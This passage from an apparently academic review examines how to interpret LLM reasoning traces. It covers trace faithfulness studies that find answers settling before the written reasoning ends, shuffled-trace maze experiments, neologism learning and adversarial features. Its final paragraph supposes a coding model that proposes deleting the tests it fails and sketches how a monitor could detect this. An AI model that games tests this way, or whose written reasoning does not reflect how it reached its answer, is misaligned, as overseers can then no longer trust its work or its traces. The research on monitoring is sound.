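The two results also concern different effects. A plan mostly works by determining what the model writes next. Regenerating the text captures this effect because the model can take a different approach, but attention suppression can't because it leaves the later text fixed. Once the model has written out a conversion to decimal, it can predict each line of arithmetic from the line before and hardly needs the sentence that proposed the conversion.

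The comparison with the nearest steps was also demanding, because reasoning usually builds on what came just before. Many annotated links are therefore short, and a method that picks only neighbouring steps will find a lot of them. A fairer test would compare linked and unlinked pairs the same distance apart. Errors in the automatic annotation of links could also hide a real match. The result is still a good reason not to read a ReasoningFlow graph as a map of the model's computation.

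### Traces that help models and tire readers

Researchers can also ask whether the traces that people understand best are the ones that models learn most from. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, trained four small Llama and Qwen models to answer questions such as where a person was working while also employed somewhere else. Each question came with a list of facts, and each model learned from one of four kinds of trace:

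- DeepSeek-R1's own traces
- summaries of those traces by GPT-4o-mini, in under 100 words
- explanations that GPT-4o-mini wrote afterwards
- short correct traces from a template, which named the relation in question and quoted the relevant fact

R1's traces gave the highest accuracy in three of the four models, with Qwen3-8B as the exception. The templated traces did worse than the summaries and explanations. Readers' ratings were nearly the reverse. Each reader rated five examples of one kind of trace from 1 to 5, on questions such as whether they could follow every step and anticipate the next one.

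| Kind of trace | Average over six questions on clarity | Mental demand |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1's traces | 3.40 | 4.65 |
| Summaries | 4.48 | 2.87 |
| Explanations | 4.28 | 2.92 |
| Templated traces | 4.77 | 2.31 |

Length could account for much of the mismatch, as it could for the gains from teacher-guided data selection. Templated traces were about 45 tokens long in the trained models' output, while R1 is known for writing at length even on simple questions. A longer trace gives a model more text to learn from, but it also gives a reader more to get through. To separate length from clarity, researchers could have people rate excerpts of equal length and train models on equal amounts of text.

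The study also covers only one fairly easy task, finding the right fact in a list. It reports 125 participants in five groups in the introduction, but 100 in four groups in the abstract and the description of the experiment. The figures in the ratings table are labelled medians but must be averages, since the median of whole-number ratings couldn't be 3.48. These problems cast little doubt on the finding that people found R1's traces the hardest to follow, because the gap is so large.

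A trace that is hard to follow can still be easy to label, because the readers had to keep track of a whole argument, while someone assigning semantic labels only has to decide what each sentence does. A long, repetitive trace full of second thoughts may tire a reader even though its sentences are plainly checks, restatements and calculations. Lee and colleagues applied ReasoningFlow to DeepSeek-R1's traces, although they measured agreement between people only on traces from QwQ-32B-Preview. Low readability ratings are therefore a weak objection to semantic decomposition, and a stronger objection to showing users raw traces as explanations.

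### Training on false or unrelated traces

Experiments that train models on traces with wrong content pose a stronger challenge. In a companion paper, *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025), Bhambri and colleagues used their template to write false traces that named the wrong type of question and quoted the wrong facts but still ended in the right answer. The table gives accuracy after training on three sets of questions.

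| Model | Questions | Answers only | Correct traces | False traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | CoTemp QA | 60.3% | 52.9% | 63.9% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | CoTemp QA | 44.7% | 39.6% | 45.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | CoTemp QA | 82.9% | 82.0% | 79.3% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | MARCO | 3.4% | 26.3% | 20.3% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | MARCO | 33.4% | 33.7% | 28.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | bAbI | 97.9% | 94.4% | 95.2% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | bAbI | 96.5% | 94.4% | 86.2% |

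Training on correct traces worked better than training on false ones in four of the seven comparisons and worse in three, so correctness mattered less than one might expect. But in five of the seven, training on correct traces worked worse than training on answers alone, which makes these short traces a poor test of why longer ones help.

In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) studied a case where traces help a great deal. They trained small models from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. The training traces recorded each cell considered by A*, a standard search algorithm that explores the most promising cells first. Because A* follows exact rules, a program can check every line of a model's trace. For one set of models, the researchers shuffled the traces, pairing each maze and its correct path with the trace from a different maze.

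| Training text | Correct paths | Share of correct paths with a valid trace |
|---|---|---|
| Path only | 10.0% | – |
| Path and the maze's own trace | 79.9% | 97.7% |
| Path and another maze's trace | 83.3% | 0% |

The model trained on shuffled traces never wrote a valid trace before a correct path, yet it did slightly better than the one trained on the right traces. On a second type of maze, with loops and open areas, its lead was much larger, at 89.1% to 56.2%. The researchers also fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, which had already learned ordinary language, and report largely consistent results.

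Reinforcement learning further weakened the connection between valid traces and correct paths. It raised the accuracy of the model trained on correct traces of the second type from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of its correct paths with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. The traces of the model trained on the first type stayed about as valid as before.

Valmeekam and colleagues also found that accuracy was high when they shuffled none or all of the traces, and lower when they shuffled only some. They conclude that consistency matters more than correctness. One possible reason is that a model trained only on correct traces can learn to rely on them, and one trained only on shuffled traces can learn to ignore them and work from the maze. Neither strategy would work reliably with a mixture.

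The content of the shuffled traces may still be useful despite this result. A model might learn from their format, which is still right, and from the general information they contain about grids, such as which cells are next to each other. The traces also give the model thousands of extra tokens, and therefore extra computation, before it commits to a path. Training on the same tokens in a random order would remove the information about grids but keep the extra length.

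*Position* (2025), a paper from the same research group, uses the maze results to argue that people should stop calling such text "reasoning" or "thinking". That goes further than the evidence, which shows that a model can benefit from a trace unrelated to the problem, but not that models like R1 produce such traces. *Thought Anchors* suggests that they don't. The distilled model's answers changed when it replaced a plan with a different one, which shouldn't happen if it had learned to ignore the content.

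The maze models show that a sentence can be easy to label semantically even if it didn't help to produce the answer. A program could correctly label every line of a shuffled trace as opening or closing a cell, but those labels wouldn't explain how the model found the path.

### Answers that settle before the trace ends

Researchers call a trace faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the answer, and valid if the answer follows from the steps. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) focuses on validity because an outside observer can check it directly. Faithfulness is harder to test, and most recent studies approach it by examining when a model's answer stops changing.

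In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tried to predict the final answers of DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b from partial reasoning traces in three ways. They trained a small classifier, or probe, on each model's hidden states, forced the model to answer early, and asked another language model whether the text so far indicated an answer. On MMLU-Redux, a set of general-knowledge questions, the probe and the forced answers were highly accurate from the start, long before the text indicated an answer. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods began near chance and improved together.

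If the probe's and the reader's accuracy rose at the same rate, the difference between the rates would be zero, meaning that the text kept pace with the hidden states. For R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For gpt-oss-120b, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so that model's text lagged behind its hidden states even on the harder GPQA-Diamond questions. Stopping as soon as the probe was confident saved up to 80% of the tokens on MMLU-Redux and 30% on GPQA-Diamond, with similar accuracy.

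Boppana and colleagues call text written after this point performative. The term may be too harsh. Someone who recalls an answer at once and then checks it will usually keep it, but the check still has a purpose.

In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on seven benchmarks. At each step, they read the probability of the correct answer from the model's hidden states and checked whether that answer had appeared in the text. The two measures agreed at 61.9% of steps. In 58.0% of the mismatches they detected, the model kept writing after the answer had already settled.

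The 61.9% agreement is hard to interpret because it isn't corrected for chance. Two unrelated yes-or-no measures that are each positive half the time would agree at 50% of steps. Both measures also track only the correct answer, so a model that had firmly settled on a wrong answer would count as undecided.

Interventions provide more useful evidence. When Li, Yang and colleagues cut traces off at steps where the answer seemed to have settled, accuracy was 7.8 percentage points higher than when they cut at random steps. This is partly to be expected, because a random cut often comes before the model has worked out the answer. Their second test is more convincing. Replacing the text of the settled steps changed accuracy by only 0.2 points, whereas replacing neighbouring or random steps lowered it more. Much of the text after an answer has settled therefore seems to have no effect on it.

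*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) reports that the answer usually settles after a single pivotal step, and that stopping soon afterwards can cut up to 55% of the trace with little loss of accuracy. Its method makes the model answer early, so it has the same weakness as forced-answer importance. The step it identifies as pivotal may be a calculation that an earlier plan had already made inevitable.

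Some traces don't contain the source of the answer. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) had models count items in a string and examined 697 traces with wrong counts. In 434 (62%), the number the model gave couldn't be derived from the visible reasoning. One leading model stopped its tally at 93, then wrote that it would "settle on 198", which was correct, so the number must have come from somewhere other than the written count. However, some companies show only a paraphrase of the trace, so some of the missing arithmetic may be in text the researchers couldn't see.

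These results limit what a reader can infer from semantic labels. A sentence such as "Let me check this" can change the answer before it has settled but have no effect afterwards. Bogdan and colleagues left out the later part of each trace, so their finding about plans applies only before the answer has settled. A reader may not be able to tell from the words whether it has. When Li, Yang and colleagues gave only the text to three language models, the models agreed well with one another but put 82% of the cases in a different category from the one the hidden states indicated.

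The labels are more informative about a whole response than about a single step. Boppana and colleagues found that backtracking, sudden realisations and reconsiderations occurred almost only in responses where the probe's prediction shifted substantially at some point. This fits ReasoningFlow's finding that models' comments on their own steps give some indication of whether those steps are right. The model was probably undecided on a question if its trace has many reversals. But the shifts in the probe's prediction didn't consistently happen at the same steps as the backtracking.

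## Whether an explanation needs units that people can name

A sentence's meaning is only a partial guide to its effect on the answer, so it is reasonable to ask whether explanations need categories with ordinary meanings. Liu and colleagues raise this question briefly when they present provenance tracing as a complement to semantic analysis. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) takes a stronger position and applies it to AI systems in general.

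### The case for new words

Their premise is that people and machines form different concepts. Each has some that the other lacks, and even concepts that seem to match will probably turn out to differ. Their example of a concept that only a machine had comes from move 37 in the second game of the 2016 match between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol. The move surprised expert players, and AlphaGo may have chosen it because it recognised a pattern that people had never singled out.

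Familiar labels can hide such differences. In 2017, OpenAI reported a "sentiment neuron", a single unit in a network whose activity tracked fairly well whether a text was positive or negative. People who hear that name tend to assume the unit responds to what they mean by sentiment, especially if they hoped to find something humanlike. Hewitt and colleagues would write "sentiment" with a subscript M, for machine, as a reminder that what the unit responds to probably differs from what people mean by the word.

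They conclude that interpretability is a communication problem, and that people should solve it as they do among themselves, by coining words. A successful word leaves out most details but still refers to something definite. A full description of a network's computation is too detailed, and the network's test scores are too general. Words can also be combined, so if people had a term for what a model treats as a good answer, they could ask for a short answer that is good in that sense.

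The argument is weakest where it moves from bias to the need for new words. The way to fix a misleading label is to test it, and that works equally well for existing words. For example, Lee, Queen and Zou tested the name "Backtracking" in ReasonOps and found that very few of the passages it covered abandoned the overall strategy. An invented name would have avoided the wrong impression, but readers couldn't have learned from it what the passages did.

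The difference between the two sets of concepts is also easy to exaggerate. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) examined a chess program that learned entirely by playing against itself, without using any human games. AlphaZero's hidden states still contained enough information to predict many human chess concepts accurately.

### Chess concepts without names

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts in AlphaZero that people lack. AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring many possible continuations. The researchers compared its hidden states along the continuation it preferred with those along worse ones. They treated a direction in the hidden states as a candidate concept if the preferred continuation scored higher along it at every step.

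The candidate concepts then went through two filters. The first removed 97.6% of them by keeping only those that an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero didn't know but could learn from examples. The second removed 27.1% of the rest because hidden states from AlphaZero's games accounted for them no better than hidden states from human games did.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn 13 of the remaining concepts, three or four each, without seeing a name for any of them. They attempted a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions to them, and then attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. A puzzle counted as solved if the player chose AlphaZero's move.

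| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Scores rose on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. The reported standard error of 0.12 looks too small, since these counts imply at least 0.3. At 0.3, the gain would still be more than two and a half times the standard error.

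A bigger problem is that the grandmasters had no comparison group. They may simply have learned to expect strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, though they think players this strong already look for unobvious ideas. They did include a comparison when they taught the weaker version of AlphaZero, which improved much less when it learned from random positions in AlphaZero's games. Giving some grandmasters random positions too would show whether the particular concepts mattered.

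If the result holds, people can learn a machine's category without being able to name it. This supports using model-centric units, but it also weakens the claim that people need new words, because the players learned from examples alone. Schut and colleagues suggest that other fields may still need a new language.

The researchers could explain individual solutions in ordinary chess terms. In one, AlphaZero uses a bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakens the enemy king's position, then retreats the bishop to the square where the grandmaster had moved it immediately. The weakness makes a later queen sacrifice work. But the researchers struggled to describe what this solution had in common with others for the same concept. Similarly, anyone can read a single Teacher Sentence, but it is hard to say what unites the sentences.

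### Features that people cannot see

Research on image classifiers provides an older and more extreme case. A classifier may change its answer when someone alters an image too slightly for a person to notice. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) proposed that the alterations exploit patterns that help predict the label. Many researchers had previously treated these adversarial examples as flaws in the classifier.

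They define a feature f as any function that turns an image x into a number. If the label y is either +1 or −1, a feature is useful when it agrees with the label on average:

E[y · f(x)] > 0

It is robustly useful if this remains true after an adversary makes the most damaging permitted change, δ, to each image:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] > 0

The outline of an ear might pass both tests, while a faint pattern of pixels might pass only the first. To find out whether such fragile features are enough to classify images, Ilyas and colleagues ran a relabelling experiment:

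1. They took a training image, such as a dog, and picked a new class, such as cat.
2. They altered the image very slightly until an ordinary classifier labelled it a cat.
3. They changed its label to "cat" and did the same for the rest of the training set.
4. They trained a new classifier on this set and tested it on normal images with the right labels.

To a person, the altered training set looks almost entirely mislabelled. These were the scores on normal test images:

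| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Reduced version of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, same new class for every image of a kind | 43.7% | 64.4% |

CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so guessing would score 10%. The last row is the strongest evidence, despite its lower scores. If every dog is labeled a cat, a classifier that relied on visible features would call the dogs in the test set cats. The correct answers must therefore come from features that people don't notice. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that as long as models rely on such features, no explanation can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model.

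Later work has narrowed this conclusion. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that don't use predictive features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such examples "adversarial bugs" and attributes them to blind spots in a particular model's weights. So an effect that people can't explain isn't always a sign of a hidden concept.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, tested whether the fragile features are useful beyond training with labels. They compared it with three kinds of training that don't use labels, such as filling in missing parts of an image. In the least favourable of the four, the fragile features kept only 30.7% of the accuracy that normal images gave on CIFAR-10, compared with 79.1% for robust features. They therefore consider the fragile features shortcuts that work for one kind of training. This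 is a good reason to doubt that the features capture anything essential about dogs or cats, but an explanation of a classifier trained with labels still has to account for them, because the classifier uses them.

There is also evidence that people can see some of what the classifiers detect. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) discusses an experiment in which people chose the label they thought a machine would give to an adversarial image. They did well above chance on most images. But picking a label from a list is much easier than describing a feature, so this only partly answers Ilyas and colleagues.

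The comparison with reasoning traces is limited because every token in a trace is visible. The closest equivalent is wording that a reader would dismiss as unimportant, such as most of the tokens Meng and colleagues swapped between models.

### Whether existing words are enough

Someone who prefers semantic categories could accept all of this and still reply that an unfamiliar concept needs a longer description rather than a new word. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim concede that such a description may exist for any concept, but object that it would be cumbersome, as if people had to define a house every time they mentioned one. Their method for teaching models new words makes it possible to compare those words with longer descriptions.

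A language model converts each token into an embedding before the rest of the network processes it. The researchers add a token with a new embedding and place it in prompts such as "Give me a ___ answer". They pair each prompt with a response that has the desired property and one that doesn't. Training then adjusts the new embedding to make the first response more likely and the second less likely. Nothing else in the model changes, so its behaviour stays the same whenever the new token is absent.

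In their one experiment on a machine's own concept, Google's Gemma model wrote several responses to each instruction and scored them itself. The best and worst responses were then used to train a new word for Gemma's concept of "good". When prompts used the word to ask for an extremely good answer, Gemma scored the answers 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 when they asked for an extremely "not good" one. Asked for a "not good" tiramisu recipe, Gemma refused to give one, and it often gave refusals its lowest scores. The new word helped reveal this preference, but the preference can be described in ordinary English.

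Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, compared new words with descriptions more systematically. They trained words for seven properties and asked the model what each word meant. A second model condensed the first model's questionnaire answers into a description. The researchers then replaced the new word in the prompt with either this description or a one-word synonym from the first model. The table shows how far each one closed the gap between the model's normal responses and the training examples.

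| Property | New word | Long description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| One sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattering | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusing | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

New words have a higher average than descriptions only because of one property, the frequent use of "like". Without it, the averages are 90% for new words and 92% for descriptions. The descriptions' failure on that property is little evidence of a limit in English, because a person could easily have written "use the word *like* often".

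*Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (Park, Ramamurthi and Terry, 2025) likewise found no general advantage for new words over ordinary instructions. For short answers, an ordinary instruction closed 94.8% of the gap and a new word closed 95.5%. For answers suited to children, the instruction closed 85.7% and the new word 69.2%. New words also don't always combine well. When both words appeared in one prompt, the figure for suitability to children fell to 23.4%, although Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues had more success with combinations.

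The synonyms provide better evidence for a gap between human and machine concepts. In an early experiment, Gemma listed "lack" as a synonym for a word that meant a single-sentence answer. Asking for "a lack answer" cut its average response from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median response of a different model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, from 37 sentences to 4. Evidently an ordinary word can affect a model in ways its dictionary meaning doesn't suggest, which is a problem for anyone who sorts sentences by what the words mean to a reader.

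However, people had already defined all of these properties in words, so each was certain to have a description. A harder test in the same study used responses to which a Gemini model assigns a higher probability than it assigns to a reference response. Like a Teacher Sentence, this category depends on another model's probabilities and not on meaning. When the prompt used a new word for the category, 66.7% of responses qualified, compared with 28.1% when the prompt contained five examples instead.

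Although this category has no ordinary description, the new word for "short" produced qualifying responses even more often, 72.2% of the time. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues argue that the model hadn't simply learned to be brief, because it rarely wrote short responses when they asked for probable responses containing many numbers. Even so, the familiar idea of brevity seems to cover much of the category. Length plays a similar role in teacher-guided data selection, where choosing the longest responses produced most of the gain.

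### What the sentences in each class do

"Teacher Sentence" is also a new term, and a precise one, but it identifies where a sentence probably comes from and not what it does. To describe what the sentences do, Liu and colleagues sorted them with SEAL's three categories, execution, reflection and transition. They left out special tokens and report three findings:

- Almost all Shared Sentences are execution.
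- Student Sentences already include some reflection and transition, and Boosted Sentences include more of both than Student or Shared Sentences do.
- Student Sentences contain more reflection in DeepSeek's distilled 8-billion-parameter model than in its 7-billion-parameter one.

Liu and colleagues conclude that the students could already reflect and change approach, and that distillation strengthened these habits. They also infer that the student behind the larger model was the more reflective of the two.

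The first finding may reflect predictability more than distillation. A sentence counts as Shared only if the three models' probabilities are close together, which happens most easily when all three are near 1. Routine calculations are highly predictable, so one would expect them to dominate this class anyway.

The other findings may be due to the text that precedes each sentence the student scores, all of which the distilled model wrote. If that text contains many reflections, the student may assign a high probability to another one even if it would rarely generate one on its own. Counting reflections in traces that the student generates alone would show whether it already produced them before distillation.

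SEAL's rules may also fit sentences poorly, because Chen and colleagues designed them for passages separated by blank lines. A passage that opens with "Wait" and continues for three more sentences counts as one reflection. A program that applied the rules to each sentence separately could label the first sentence as reflection and the other three as execution.

None of the three findings concerns Teacher Sentences, the class that matters most to Liu and colleagues' argument. The paper describes this class from examples instead. In mathematics, Teacher Sentences are mainly explicit operations and, less often, checks of those operations and of the solution's logic. In science, they are more often reviews of the reasoning so far or recall of relevant knowledge. This description gives some idea of the class but hardly distinguishes it from other sentences, because calculating, checking and recalling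 make up much of any reasoning trace.

The method for training new words might produce a better description. A researcher could train a word on pairs of traces, one with many Teacher Sentences and one with few, and ask the model what the word means. The researcher could then put the answer into a prompt and check whether the number of Teacher Sentences increases. The traces in each pair should be equally long, or the word might come to mean "long".

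### How far provenance tracing is independent of human categories

Liu and colleagues need human categories to describe what their classes contain, but not to assign sentences to them. The assignment doesn't depend on meaning, so a plan, a check and a meaningless string of words all get the same label if the three models give them the same probabilities.

The model-centric decomposition depends on human decisions. The punctuation rule divides traces into sentences, which are units of human writing, and their boundaries may not match the points where the models' behaviour changes. Annotators set the threshold for Shared Sentences by eye, after the researchers had explained the four classes and the aim of the analysis. The researchers also chose which models to compare and set the number of classes at four. Their claim that the model itself induces the decomposition is therefore too strong.

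New names haven't removed the risk of bias either. "Boosted" suggests that distillation made a sentence more likely, which isn't always true. "Teacher" can suggest good reasoning, although a teacher model also makes mistakes.

A Teacher Sentence is also not a machine concept in the sense that Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim intend. AlphaZero's concepts are directions in its own hidden states. The provenance classes come from researchers' comparison of three models, and there is no evidence that the distilled model represents the distinction internally. Even if machines have concepts that people lack, it doesn't follow that these four classes are among them.

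### Training, prediction and oversight

Another objection to unnamed units is that a class nobody can describe won't help people predict or oversee what a model does. How serious this objection is depends on the purpose of the explanation.

Names matter least for improving training. A program can count Teacher Sentences and select responses without anyone knowing what the sentences do. Similarly, Ilyas and colleagues took a classifier that was hard to fool and rebuilt training images to preserve mainly the features it used, by matching the activity in its last hidden layer. Ordinary training on the rebuilt images produced a classifier that was also harder to fool, though nobody had named the features. Li, Wang and colleagues later found that this robustness was limited against stronger attacks. They argue that true robustness requires dealing with weaknesses in the model as well as in the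 data, and suggest training against attacks in several kinds of learning at once, which wouldn't require naming the features either.

Behaviour can be predicted from units with or without names. The transformer in ReasonOps predicted correct answers from operators that it received only as numbers. People can also make some predictions without names. The grandmasters were in effect predicting AlphaZero's moves, but in positions chosen to illustrate the concepts they had just studied. In an unfamiliar situation, a person has to recognise whether a category applies. Someone who knows that a model usually rechecks doubtful calculations has some idea of how it might handle a tax return. They could infer much less from knowing that half of its sentences in mathematics are Teacher Sentences.

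Human oversight depends most on names because overseers have to decide whether a behaviour is acceptable, explain that decision to others and write rules for future cases. Unnamed units could still be useful, since a program can raise an alarm when the mix of classes changes, even if nobody can describe them. But someone would then have to read the trace and describe the behaviour in ordinary words before deciding what to do about it.

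Suppose a distilled model that writes code starts proposing to delete the tests it fails. A semantic label such as "avoiding a test" would let a monitor find the sentences that propose this. Developers could then investigate the sentences' provenance by comparing their probabilities under the teacher and the student. The comparison would suggest whether to look first at the teacher's traces or at the student's earlier training.
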